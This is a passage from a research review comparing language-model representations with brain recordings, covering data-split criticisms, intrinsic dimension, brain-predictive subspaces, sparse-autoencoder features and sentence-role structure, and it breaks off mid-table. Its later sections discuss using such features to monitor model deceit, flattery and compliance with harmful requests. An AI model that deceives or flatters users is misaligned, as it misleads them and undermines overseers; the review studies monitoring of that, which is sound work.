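The 2025 preprint *Illusions of alignment...*, by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, took the criticism further. Nastase (2025) assessed it in detail in *Open reviews*. He co-authored the podcast study on layer timing, so he has a stake in this field. By his account, Hadidi and colleagues found that two more of the original conclusions effectively disappear with contiguous splits: that models that read only from left to right match the brain better than models that read in both directions, and that better next-word prediction goes with a better match. They also found that a predictor containing only position and word rate sometimes scored about as well as the language models.

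Nastase calls the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but warns against extending it to the whole field. Most of the studies he checked had used contiguous splits, though he admits his selection was biased towards work he knew. Those that did include the study of forecasts by Caucheteux and colleagues and the work of Antonello and colleagues, who test on a separate story. He says all the work he did with Hasson's laboratory also used contiguous splits, which would include the podcast study, though he doesn't name it. Yang and colleagues chose their split to avoid the problem that Feghhi and colleagues had raised.

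*Contextual feature extraction hierarchies converge in large language models and the brain* (Mischler et al., 2024) relates model layers to distance from the brain's sensory areas using intracranial recordings, but it used shuffled splits. Nastase thinks the leak from such splits may be less serious in ECoG. The Fedorenko results partly support this view, since the layer profiles were similar under shuffled and contiguous splits. But in those results, the predictor without any language still accounted for more than half of the score. The study by Mischler and colleagues therefore needs repeating with contiguous splits before it can count as strong support for the map claim.

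Nastase also argues that the re-analysed data sets are unusual. They contain few people, and two of the three use isolated sentences or short passages, which give a language model little context. A larger study by Caucheteux and King, with about 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG, again found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores.

He also objects to the choice of voxels. The re-analyses concentrate on voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. These voxels may respond strongly to every sentence, which would leave little variation between sentences for an encoding model to predict. Responses elsewhere in the brain might depend more on what a sentence means.

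Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any data set with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features might have a much larger advantage. The Blank data contain 1,317 images in total, while Antonello and colleagues had about 33,000 per listener. A failure to beat chance on the smaller set is therefore weak evidence about results on the larger one.

But contiguous splits don't remove every confound. For example, the drift that Antonello and colleagues found at the start of scans recurs from story to story. To guard against other simple explanations, many fMRI studies since 2016 have included word rate and speech sounds as separate predictors. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) tested whether embeddings correlate with brain activity merely because they have so many dimensions. The correlations remained after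 Parra reduced the number of dimensions, and they were specific to models trained on human language.

### An audit in which no model passed

The harshest result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, an audit of recordings from three sources: the podcast ECoG data, a second intracranial collection called Brain Treebank, and MEG-MASC, a collection of MEG recordings. A model passed only if it met four requirements:

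- **Prediction:** its embeddings predict brain activity better than simple timing and word features, and better than the best of several control versions.
- **Pattern:** its relations to different brain sites resemble the relations of those sites to one another.
- **Specific parts:** removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, harms predictions for the matching brain response more than for others.
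- **Reliability:** its results come close to the agreement between repeated brain recordings.

The controls included random numbers that change as slowly as real embeddings, embeddings shifted in time, embeddings of shuffled text, and embeddings with the wrong layer labels. None of the 146 combinations in the final analysis met any of the four requirements.

To check that the test could be passed, Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and the signal met all four requirements. When real brain recordings were used in place of the model, they met the pattern requirement in Brain Treebank but not in the podcast data. The test can therefore detect some real structure, but not in every data set.

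A better reason to doubt that the audit explains the match away is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction stage had a positive brain score before any control was added. Even worthless predictions should correlate positively with brain activity about half the time, and other researchers have repeatedly obtained positive scores from the same podcast recordings. The low count suggests that these encoding models barely worked, so in most cases there was no successful prediction for a control to explain.

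The requirements could also reject a real match. The best of several noisy control scores will often be high by luck. Embeddings with the wrong layer labels still come from the same language model, so a match spread evenly across the layers would fail to beat them. Jia accepts that the controls can absorb some real language-related structure. The audit is also narrow, since 134 of the 146 combinations come from MEG-MASC and no model has more than 1.7 billion parameters. It offers a useful standard for strong claims but is weak evidence that the match doesn't exist.

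### Prediction or generally useful features

The advantage of the middle layers remains after the change to contiguous splits, and on the Pereira data it appeared only after that change. This advantage is hard to reconcile with the theory that brains and models match because both predict upcoming words. If prediction were the reason, the last layers should match best, because they predict the next word most accurately.

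In *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?*, Antonello and Huth propose that prediction is just one demanding task that forces a model to discover generally useful features of language, and that brains acquire similar features from similar input, whatever task they are solving. Better predictors often match the brain better, as Antonello and Huth also found, and their account can explain this without assuming that the brain is trying to predict words.

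Researchers dispute the evidence that the brain predicts words. In a 2026 version of their study, Azizpour and colleagues argue that embeddings can predict brain activity before a word begins even if the brain has not activated that word in advance. The journal *eLife* judged the finding valuable but the evidence for it incomplete.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) tested the two accounts layer by layer in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. They used the podcast ECoG data and fMRI recordings of three people who had each heard about 20 hours of stories. For each layer of six language models, they calculated how well its embeddings could predict the next word. Next-word prediction improved steadily up to the last layer, but the layer that best predicted brain activity was between 40 and 70 per cent of the way through the model.

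They then measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its embeddings vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but an ant walking on it can move in only two independent directions. Similarly, a layer's embeddings may each contain thousands of numbers but lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

The estimate relies on distances between neighbouring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

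$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

To include twice as many neighbours around a point, the radius must grow by about 41 per cent in two dimensions but only 7 per cent in ten. An estimator measures such ratios across many points and uses them to infer the dimension $d$. Cheng and colleagues applied one to the embeddings of 10,000 text fragments, each 20 words long and unrelated to the stories.

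Intrinsic dimension was usually highest in the middle layers, close to where brain scores peaked. Across the six language models, it had a correlation with brain score of 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. Surprisal correlated more weakly with brain score, at −0.63 for fMRI and −0.31 for ECoG. Values near −1 would have supported the prediction account. When a regression on the fMRI results included both intrinsic dimension and surprisal, surprisal had no remaining effect.

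The correlations are less impressive than they look, because two curves that each rise and fall once will correlate well if they peak at about the same layer. As in the podcast study, neighbouring layers are also too similar to count as independent observations. A comparison over the course of training is more persuasive. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the peaks in intrinsic dimension and brain score both developed during training and ended up at almost the same layer. The number of layers stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why the peaks appeared.

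A high intrinsic dimension is not enough to produce a good match. Cheng and colleagues assigned random features to words and increased the features' intrinsic dimension beyond 150. The brain scores of these features levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language, some of which help to predict brain activity. In tests of what each layer contains, information about meaning was easiest to extract from layers near the peak in intrinsic dimension.

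### Tests of the intrinsic dimension account

*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models of between 8 and 21 billion parameters and seven Japanese speakers who held conversations in an fMRI scanner. Brain scores again peaked in the middle layers, both when people spoke and when they listened. The scores correlated strongly with intrinsic dimension when the model received at least four seconds of preceding dialogue.

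By contrast, Yang and colleagues' three-language study found that neither intrinsic dimension nor surprisal followed the same curve as brain scores across the layers of multilingual BERT. Intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12. They call the brain-score curve U-shaped but also write that the middle layers performed better, so they presumably mean an upside-down U.

Yang and colleagues measured dimension on the words of the story, whereas Cheng and colleagues used unrelated text. This probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement, because Nakagi and colleagues also used the material their participants heard and still found a strong correlation. Yang and colleagues also used a different estimator and a model that reads in both directions, while all the language models in the other two studies read from left to right. In addition, Yang and colleagues found few significant differences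 between layers, so there was little to explain. Analyzing all three sets of recordings with the same models and estimator would help settle the disagreement.

Even if the account is right, it gives an overseer only one number per layer. Two layers with the same intrinsic dimension could represent entirely different things, and Cheng and colleagues say the measure doesn't reveal what the dimensions are. The measure could suggest that the middle layers are a good place to look for rich concepts, but an overseer could learn this from the model alone, without brain recordings.

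In the dialogue study, Nakagi and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the embeddings, and brain scores fell most when they removed information about which words occurred. In a middle layer, scores fell by 42 per cent for speaking and 34 per cent for listening. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some kinds of information took up far more dimensions than others, and removing more dimensions tends to lower scores more. Still, the result hints that the shared features include which words occurred, and it fits the evidence from the Pereira data that individual words account for much of the match.

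### Speech models and features people already know

Researchers have made the most progress in naming the features that brains and models share by studying speech models, which take in sound instead of text. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these models, including Whisper, with the podcast ECoG recordings. *PLOS Computational Biology* published the study in October 2026.

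They described the podcast with six sets of features that people can interpret. Three concern sound: the energy at each pitch, how that energy changes, and whether anyone is speaking. The others cover speech sounds, grammar and meaning. For meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about every word, such as whether it expresses personal values or beliefs. GPT-4 answered once for the word alone and twice with a few seconds of preceding speech.

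The researchers calculated how much of the speech models' success these features could explain, using essentially the same measure that Feghhi and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL. All the tests used contiguous splits, which avoid the leak that affected the Pereira results.

The interpretable features accounted for nearly all of the explained variance in the early layers of the speech models and a substantial majority in later layers. Later layers also shared less information about sound with the brain and more about meaning. These results support an order within the speech models that people can describe in familiar terms, but they don't show that it matches an order in the brain.

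Lower-level features such as sounds didn't explain everything. Shimizu and colleagues found that speech models also capture information about meaning beyond these features, and that they capture more of it when they are larger or have longer contexts. The result may not carry over to text models either, because speech models have direct access to the sounds that drive activity in auditory areas, while text models have to match the brain through words alone.

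The advantage of middle layers is also less clear in speech models. Ciferri and colleagues conclude that these layers give the best match in large speech models, but Shimizu and colleagues cite several studies in which brain scores rise almost to the last layers.

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, write features from scratch as computer code, with no training on data. The agent revised the features according to how well a regression on them predicted brain recordings. For ECoG responses to sound, it found readable features that predicted activity accurately and improved the predictions of opaque models when combined with them. Readable features also made errors easier to spot, and in an fMRI data set on language they helped reveal a confound.

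When familiar features explain a match, people can say what the model and the brain share, which supports the premise that shared content is readable. The drawback for oversight is that people chose those features in advance. An overseer who wants to know whether a passage expresses personal values can check the text directly, as Shimizu and colleagues did with GPT-4, without examining a brain or a speech model's layers. Anything new to the overseer would have to come from the part of the match that the features don't explain, and nobody has yet identified what that part contains.

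## How much of a model's representation the brain match covers

Embeddings can predict brain activity well even if only a small part of their content has a counterpart in the brain, and that part may not include concepts such as deceit. Several studies from 2026 measured how much of the embeddings' content contributes to the prediction and tried to describe that part.

### Twenty directions out of 1,600

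Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, looked for the brain-predictive subspace, the directions in an embedding that are enough to predict brain activity. They used the podcast ECoG data, depth-electrode recordings of three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. They took embeddings from five trained language models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, and from one untrained model.

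Their method, reduced-rank regression, begins with an ordinary ridge regression from the embeddings $X$ to all the recording sites at once. This produces a matrix of weights $W$ with one column per site. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, but the weights for every site are some mixture of the same two lists of numbers. Two directions in the embedding then carry everything the regression uses. Real weights only come close to such a pattern, so the method finds the $k$ patterns across sites, $V_k$, that account for most of the variation in the predictions $\hat{Y}$. It then converts them into $k$ directions in the embedding:

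$$\hat{Y} = XW, \qquad A_k = W V_k$$

Paris and Finn discarded everything in the embeddings outside these directions, fitted a new regression and tested it on held-out recordings. They repeated this with increasing values of $k$, which they call the rank. They considered the subspace complete once weakly, moderately and strongly predicted sites had all reached 99 per cent of their best brain score.

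In the podcast data, the average rank needed across models and layers was 20. That would be 1.25 per cent of the 1,600 embedding dimensions in GPT-2 XL, 2.6 per cent of the 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.5 per cent of the 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. Paris and Finn put the share at 1 to 3 per cent across the three data sets. The small subspace often predicted held-out brain activity better than the full embedding did, probably because it left out directions that added more noise than signal.

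For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no brain data and finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. PCA generally needed hundreds of dimensions to predict brain activity as well. Goldstein and colleagues kept only 50 such directions per layer in the podcast study, so they probably lost some predictive information.

The subspace is partly shared between people. Paris and Finn derived it from all but one participant, then fitted a new regression within it for the remaining person. In the podcast and fMRI data, this took about as many directions as when that person's own recordings had helped define the subspace. The subspace transferred less well to a different data set, though still better than PCA directions did. Part of the loss came from the change of text, since the embeddings' own main directions also differed between data sets.

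Cheng and colleagues found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predict the brain better, which is consistent with these results. Intrinsic dimension measures how many features a layer contains, while the rank measures how many directions the regression uses. A layer with more features is more likely to include the few that the recordings reflect.

Earlier work had also found a small number of directions. *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021) compared many representations of language and found that a few dimensions described much of how they differed. When projected onto the brain, the main dimension broadly matched the known hierarchy of language processing. But these dimensions describe how whole representations differ, while Paris and Finn's describe how words differ within one layer.

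### What the subspace contains

Paris and Finn tested which properties of a word they could decode more accurately from the subspace than from the same number of PCA directions. In all three data sets, these included the word's position in its sentence and the uncertainty in GPT-2's prediction of what would come next. Concreteness, which is how easily people can see or touch what a word refers to, stood out in the fMRI data but not in the electrode recordings. Overall, the properties with the greatest advantage were similar in the two sets of electrode recordings ($r$ = 0.70), but neither set resembled fMRI ($r$ = −0.11 and −0.12). The contents of the subspace therefore depend partly on the recording method.

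Loudness was also easier to decode from the subspace, even though the language models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn suggest that the subspace preserves features of the text that tend to accompany loud speech. So a direction can help predict a listener's brain activity without being a concept the listener and the model share.

The size of the subspace also depends on the minimum brain score used to select sites. Paris and Finn left out groups of sites whose best brain score was 0.005 or less. When they removed this limit, the required rank rose by about 1,000 for some layers. The limit is reasonable, since scores that low are close to noise, but it means that a rank of 20 mainly describes the sites that an encoding model can predict.

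The 99 per cent rule is harder on rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 10 of the podcast's 5,000 words and shifts activity at one electrode by half a standard deviation each time. The share of variance it explains is

$$0.002 \times 0.998 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.0005$$

or 0.05 per cent. If the encoding model explains 4 per cent of the variance in total, removing this concept lowers the brain score by about 0.6 per cent. The subspace would still count as complete without it. Signs of deceit could easily be this rare in an ordinary story.

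### Replacing raw embeddings with readable features

Reduced-rank regression finds directions without labeling what they mean. *Disentangling Superpositions* explains why it is hard to read meanings from regression weights on ordinary embeddings. A model can represent more features in an embedding than the embedding has dimensions, so the features overlap. Different combinations of meanings can then produce exactly the same prediction.

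Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, replaced the raw embeddings with features from sparse autoencoders. Eight people had listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner (3 tesla is usual). Most analyses used only left-hemisphere voxels whose signal had a standard deviation at least 0.4 times that of the noise. This corresponds to a noise ceiling of at least 0.57 when responses are averaged over the three playings.

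The features came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over all the tokens in a sentence. They also included the sentence's average surprisal as a separate predictor, to distinguish the effects of difficulty and content.

For each voxel, they first chose features with LASSO, a type of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero by penalising the sum of their absolute values instead of their squares. They then fitted a ridge regression to the remaining features. The procedure kept an average of 18 of the roughly 32,000 candidate features per voxel, and these predicted brain activity about as well as the raw embeddings did.

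The number 18 is less remarkable than it looks. Lepori and colleagues ran the same selection on the raw embeddings, and a similar number of their 2,304 dimensions survived. The advantage of the features is that people can often tell what they respond to. These are some of the features that the regressions chose most often:

| Feature | Texts that activate it | Number in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | informal talk about feelings and relationships | 40 |
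| Token count | sentences made up of few tokens | 44 and 71 |
| Scenes | descriptions of places and scenes | 79 |
| Technical vocabulary | specialist terms | 82 |
| People | public figures taking part in events | 94 |
| Questions | questions about ideas, processes or existence | 389 |
| Consequences | statements about results | 1,916 |

Some features recurred in all eight participants. Earlier work on these recordings had identified voxels that respond more strongly to abstract sentences. Lepori and colleagues examined 160 of these voxels and found that the scenes feature lowered predicted activity in 156 of them, while the emotions feature raised it in 144. The autoencoder was trained without abstractness labels or brain data, so this agreement with the earlier work is good evidence that people can interpret part of what models and brains share.

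The match includes token-count features, which probably track how unusual the vocabulary is rather than what the sentence means. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained more words that the model had to split, and such words are usually rare. Surprisal alone also did well in the frontal language areas. Adding features clearly helped in the temporal areas but produced no significant improvement in the middle frontal gyrus, so the match there gives little sign of shared concepts.

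The choice of features for a single voxel is also unstable. Lepori and colleagues split the 200 sentences into halves and repeated the selection on each. Of the 15 features chosen most often overall, 11 were the same in both halves. But for an individual voxel, only 24 per cent of the features chosen in either half appeared in both if the voxel preferred abstract sentences, and 19 per cent if it preferred concrete ones. The readable description is therefore more reliable for a group of voxels than for a single voxel.

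### A feature profile for people

Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but fitted neither of the two main patterns from earlier work, difficulty and abstractness. Lepori and colleagues examined 160 of these and found 32 that shared ten features, including emotions, pronouns and people taking action. They then searched for the same profile in 1,490 more voxels, which could be anywhere in the left hemisphere.

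In five of the eight participants, the search found enough matching voxels to compare their locations. About 80 per cent of these voxels lay in a region around the left temporo-parietal junction that other studies have linked to reasoning about what people think and want. Only 23 per cent of the voxels that the ten features predicted well but in a different pattern lay there. This is a stronger test than naming features after the fact, because the search started from a description in words and found voxels in a plausible part of the brain.

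An overseer has good reason to care about this region, since following a lie requires tracking what someone else believes. But the features only describe sentences about people and relationships. The participants also didn't do a separate task to locate the areas they use to reason about minds, and Lepori and colleagues don't claim to have found those areas.

The search suggests that concepts about people may lie largely outside the language network. Within the network, features chosen for one area predicted the other areas almost as well as they predicted that area, with average normalised scores of 0.50 between areas and 0.51 within an area. Features transferred less well between people, at 0.49 compared with 0.61 within one person.

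Faster recordings may reveal differences that fMRI blurs. *Back to the Feature* combined sparse features with ECoG recordings of people listening to a story. It found different sets of features for the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and for the periods before and after a word began. These areas and periods had looked alike with the raw embedding dimensions.

### How much of the match is about meaning?

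In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) sorted all of a layer's features into types before fitting their encoding models. They trained sparse autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories.

GPT-4, another language model, did the first round of labelling. For each feature, it received the 20 tokens that activated the feature most, with a few words of context, and classified the feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction or other. A semantic feature responds to tokens that share some meaning, such as words for physical objects or verbs like "believed" and "wanted". A lexical feature responds to the form of words, such as the ending "-ness".

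At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, near the peak for this model, the results were:

| Features in the encoding model | Brain score | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic | 0.285 | 94% |
| Random, same number as semantic | 0.198 | 65% |
| All except semantic | 0.189 | 62% |
| Syntactic | 0.127 | 42% |
| Lexical | 0.019 | 6% |

The semantic features that reach 94 per cent do better than a random selection of the same size, but they make up 41 per cent of all the features in this layer, or about 6,700. The other features reach 62 per cent without them, so much of what predicts brain activity is available from both groups. Guo and colleagues attributed 52 per cent of the variance explained by the full encoding model to semantic features alone, and found that 28 per cent was shared between feature types.

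The large semantic share is also compatible with the evidence from the Pereira data that individual words account for much of the match. A feature that responds to "dog", "house" and "car" counts as semantic here, even though it doesn't encode who did what to whom. The near-zero score for lexical features shows that word endings and spellings contribute little, but this doesn't establish that combinations of words contribute a lot.

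Guo and colleagues had two graduate students in computational linguistics check GPT-4's labels by independently sorting 500 features, 100 from each of GPT-4's types. The paper reports 14 per cent disagreement with GPT-4, but its table of the labels implies about 21 per cent, mostly because the students' labels often differed from GPT-4's on the "other" type. According to the text, the students relabelled 11 per cent of the features that GPT-4 labelled semantic, but the table implies 18 per cent.

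Errors on this scale probably don't change the main result. When Guo and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the labels at random, semantic features still contributed the most, although their separate contribution fell by about a quarter. A second language model, Claude 3 Opus, also agreed closely with GPT-4 on which features were semantic. These checks show that the labels are repeatable, but not that a short label captures everything a feature responds to, and the responses it misses could matter most for oversight.

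### Features on the map of the cortex

Guo and colleagues also asked whether semantic features match the brain areas that neuroscientists would expect. They divided the features into five groups: concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and places. Before examining their own results, they used three earlier studies of meaning in the brain to make a prediction for each group. For example, they expected emotion features to best predict activity in the anterior temporal lobe and part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

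The five groups and five brain regions gave 25 combinations, and the earlier studies predicted 10 of them. Seven combinations were significant after correction for multiple tests, including six of the predicted ones. If the seven had fallen at random, an average of about 2.8 would have been among the predicted 10, and the chance of six or more would have been only 0.7 per cent. Ratings of individual words for concreteness, emotion and social content gave just two significant combinations, so the features capture something that such ratings miss.

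The match with earlier maps is encouraging but rough. The paper lists eight combinations, although it counts seven, and their brain scores range from 0.119 to 0.141. The three earlier studies are also less independent than the paper suggests, since two of them came from the same laboratory. The regions are large, so an overseer who knows that a feature about emotions matches the anterior temporal lobe has learned little beyond the feature's label.

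Guo and colleagues also replaced the semantic features with their average values and found that the encoding model's predictions became much worse. The reported drop of 0.14 in explained variance is larger than the 0.092 that the full encoding model explained, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. This replacement affected only the predictions of brain activity, not the language model's output.

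### General features and fine-grained ones

A readable feature is more useful to an overseer if it is specific. An overseer learns much more from "this text flatters someone to get money" than from "this text is about people". Lepori and colleagues could compare general features with specific ones because their main autoencoder sorts features by how widely they apply.

It is called a Matryoshka autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. A standard sparse autoencoder only has to rebuild an embedding $x$ from all its features together. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to rebuild it from the first 128 features alone, then from the first 512, and so on. Its reconstruction error is the sum

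$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2, \qquad m \in \{128,\ 512,\ 2048,\ 8192,\ 32768\}$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. The first 128 must give a rough description of any text, so they tend to represent properties that apply widely. Later features fill in the details.

The encoding models for the language network relied mainly on the first 128 features, which are 0.4 per cent of the total. Regressions restricted to these 128 predicted brain activity better than regressions that could use any of the more than 30,000 others. The first 128 also predicted best in a separate set of brain recordings from people listening to nine stories of about five minutes each.

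Part of this advantage comes from the small number of sentences. The table shows how many features in each set were active in the 200 sentences of the main experiment:

| Features | Number of features | Active in at least 1 sentence | Active in at least 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 128 | 128 | 95% | 45 |
| 129 to 512 | 384 | 89% | 48 |
| 513 to 2,048 | 1,536 | 77% | 41 |
| 2,049 to 8,192 | 6,144 | 55% | 51 |
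| Above 8,192 | 24,576 | 24% | 37 |

Three quarters of the most specific features were never active, so the experiment could not test them. A feature that is active in exactly one sentence also adds nothing to the brain score, even if the brain represents the same concept perfectly. The regression can learn a weight for the feature only if that sentence is in the training set, and then the feature is never active in the test set.

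Lepori and colleagues argue that inactive features don't explain the whole result, because each set has a similar number of features that are active in at least 50 sentences. This is a fair reply for common features, but a feature active in a quarter of all sentences is unlikely to represent a rare concept, whichever set it belongs to. Averaging over the tokens of a sentence also weakens specific features, since a feature that responds strongly to one word in ten loses nine tenths of its strength.

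### General without being the main axes of variance

The preference for general features seems to conflict with Paris and Finn's finding that the brain-predictive directions are not the main axes of variance. The first 128 features and the leading PCA directions are both fitted to reconstruct embeddings with as little error as possible, so one might expect them to capture much of the same information.

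They can differ partly because the brain match doesn't use all the general features equally. The regression for a voxel keeps about 18 features. Others among the first 128 may account for a lot of variance in the embeddings without helping to predict brain activity. PCA includes these large but unhelpful variations before smaller ones that help.

PCA directions must be at right angles to each other and are ordered by variance alone, and a feature's direction can be a combination of many of them. Suppose the direction for scenes is spread evenly over 100 PCA directions, with a weight of 0.1 on each. Its squared length is $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, and the first 20 PCA directions contain only a fifth of that. PCA needs all 100 to recover the feature completely, whereas reduced-rank regression could capture it with a single direction.

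"General" in the first case means a feature helps describe many kinds of text. "Main axis of variance" means embeddings spread out widely in that direction. A feature can apply to nearly every text and still change the embeddings only slightly.

A rank of 20 also doesn't mean that brains and models share 20 concepts. Lepori and colleagues' regressions for the language network used 828 different features at least once, and one direction in the subspace may combine many features in fixed proportions. For example, it could rise with emotions and fall with scenes and long words. The sparse features make the match easier to interpret, while the subspace shows how few independent combinations prediction requires. This explanation of how the two studies' results fit together still needs testing, because the studies used different language models and mostly different recordings. Projecting the general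 features onto a brain-predictive subspace from the same model and recordings would test it.

### Deceit, specialist knowledge and noise

The evidence for a readable shared core is fairly strong. Brain recordings from different people lead to many of the same features, which often fit what neuroscientists already knew about the brain areas involved. The core is not tied to one language, since Zada and colleagues found that encoding models fitted to English speakers also worked for Chinese and French speakers.

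But the features in this core are too broad to answer many of an overseer's questions. The technical-vocabulary feature, for example, could show that a model is processing specialist material, though it might be active for both a painkiller recipe and a nerve agent recipe. To tell these apart, an overseer would need features much further down the list, and the brain evidence doesn't show that those features resemble human concepts.

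Deceit is a further problem because an overseer wants to know whether the model itself is deceiving its user. A feature for verbs such as "believed" can be active when a text mentions what someone thinks, whether or not the belief is true. Even a feature specifically for lying, found with recordings of people listening to stories, might only mark stories in which someone lies. The listeners are following another person's lie, not telling one, so their recordings contain no obvious counterpart to a model's own deception.

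None of this shows that brains and models differ in their specific concepts. People can tell a lie from a mistake and a poodle from a terrier, so the brain must represent such distinctions. If the recordings don't reveal them, the most likely reason is that the recordings are too coarse or the stories are too short.

An fMRI voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If some of them respond to promises and others nearby respond to threats, the voxel may respond to both, and a general feature for people talking to each other would then predict its activity best. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that the result was not inevitable, because general features could have been irrelevant to the brain. That is a good argument that the brain and the model share the general features, but it doesn't show whether they share the specific ones.

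Paris and Finn leave a similar question open. Their subspace may be small because the recordings contain so little signal that a few dozen directions can capture it, or because the models lack some of the information that the brain represents. Better recordings should increase the number of shared directions in the first case, but in the second they would mainly expose more brain activity that the models can't predict. Because noise limits how much overlap a study can detect, a rank of 20 is better read as the overlap detectable in current recordings than as the amount that exists.

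Starting from a language model's features also can't reveal concepts that only the brain has. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* addresses this by decomposing fMRI responses and language-model representations into one common set of sparse features, then labeling each feature by how much it helps to predict the brain responses and the model representations. Language about the body, family and action tended to be specific to the brain, while colloquial expressions tended to be specific to the model. Family is closely related to the people-related content that Lepori and colleagues found to be shared, which suggests that even familiar topics may match only in part.

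The most direct test for oversight would compare the features that match the brain with those that are active when a model misbehaves. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) provides much of what this test needs. Sun, Lu and colleagues clustered the sparse features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups by how they responded to different tasks. The groups predicted activity in language-related brain regions better than the model's standard embeddings did (an average score of 0.407 versus 0.367).

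Sun and colleagues also linked groups of features to specific failures, including false statements, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Altering these groups changed how often the failures occurred, so researchers can use them to monitor a model whether or not they match the brain. If these groups also ranked among the best predictors of brain activity, that would be the first good sign that the shared core includes what an overseer needs to know. An overseer who relied on brain-matched features would be monitoring the wrong ones if these groups ranked low.

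## Sentences that brains and models organise differently

The features that brains and models share mostly describe what a text is about, such as people, places or emotions. But "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are about the same things and describe different events. To tell them apart, a listener has to work out the semantic roles, or who did what to whom. The dog is the agent in the first sentence and the patient, the one acted on, in the second. Brains and models could represent the words in both sentences similarly and still combine them differently.

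In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025, revised 2026) paired sentences that shared most of their words and used fMRI to measure how similarly the brain responded to the two sentences in each pair. A model that sorts words by role fitted these similarities better than transformer embeddings did.

### Six sets of 18 sentences

The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. Each set starts from a base sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add an adjective, a time or a place, and others replace a noun or the verb. The critical variants swap the nouns' roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these, both sentences come from the same set and share many words, so telling them apart depends more on structure.

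Thirty native English speakers read the sentences one at a time in a 7-tesla scanner, usually seeing each one four times, and answered occasional questions about what they had just read. The researchers excluded nine others, seven for too many wrong answers and two for moving their heads. A separate group of 486 people rated the similarity of 918 sentence pairs online, giving each pair an average of 22 ratings.

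### Similarity instead of prediction

Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis rather than fitting an encoding model. This method checks whether sentences that are similar in one system are also similar in another. For each participant, they compared the patterns of voxel activity for every pair of sentences using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They did much the same with each model's representations. Then they calculated the rank correlation between the brain and model similarities, controlling for differences in sentence length.

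This method has no weights to fit, so the whole embedding counts, including the parts that an encoding model could ignore.

The main comparison was between four ways of representing a sentence:

- **Averaged words:** the average of the words' static embeddings, which contains no information about word order.
- **Transformers:** the embeddings of five networks, including one from OpenAI, with their correlations averaged.
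- **Graph:** a diagram of the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them. Two sentences are similar if their diagrams share many links.
- **Roles:** a separate average of static embeddings for each of eight roles, such as agent, patient, time and location. GPT-4 assigned the words to roles.

In the role model, the similarity of two sentences is a weighted average over roles:

$$S = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

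If both sentences have a word in role $r$, $s_r$ is 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of the two role embeddings. If only one does, $s_r$ is 0. The weight $w_r$ is 3 for the verb, 2 for the main participants and 0.5 for details such as time and location.

Suppose any two different words have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and compare two sentences with "the dog bit the man":

| Sentence | Averaged words | Roles |
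|---|---|---|
| The man bit the dog | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| The dog bit the man in the park yesterday | 0.91 | 1.31 |

For the swapped sentence, the verb scores 1.5 and the agent and patient score 0.8 each, so $S = (3 \times 1.5 + 2 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.8)/7 = 1.10$. Averaging the words makes the swapped sentence look identical to the original and the longer sentence look less similar. The role model instead ranks the longer sentence as more similar to the original than the swapped one. Brain recordings can show which ranking fits better.

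### The brain does not follow word overlap

These are the correlations for the 918 pairs, using voxels in the language network:

| Representation | Correlation with brain similarities | Correlation with people's ratings |
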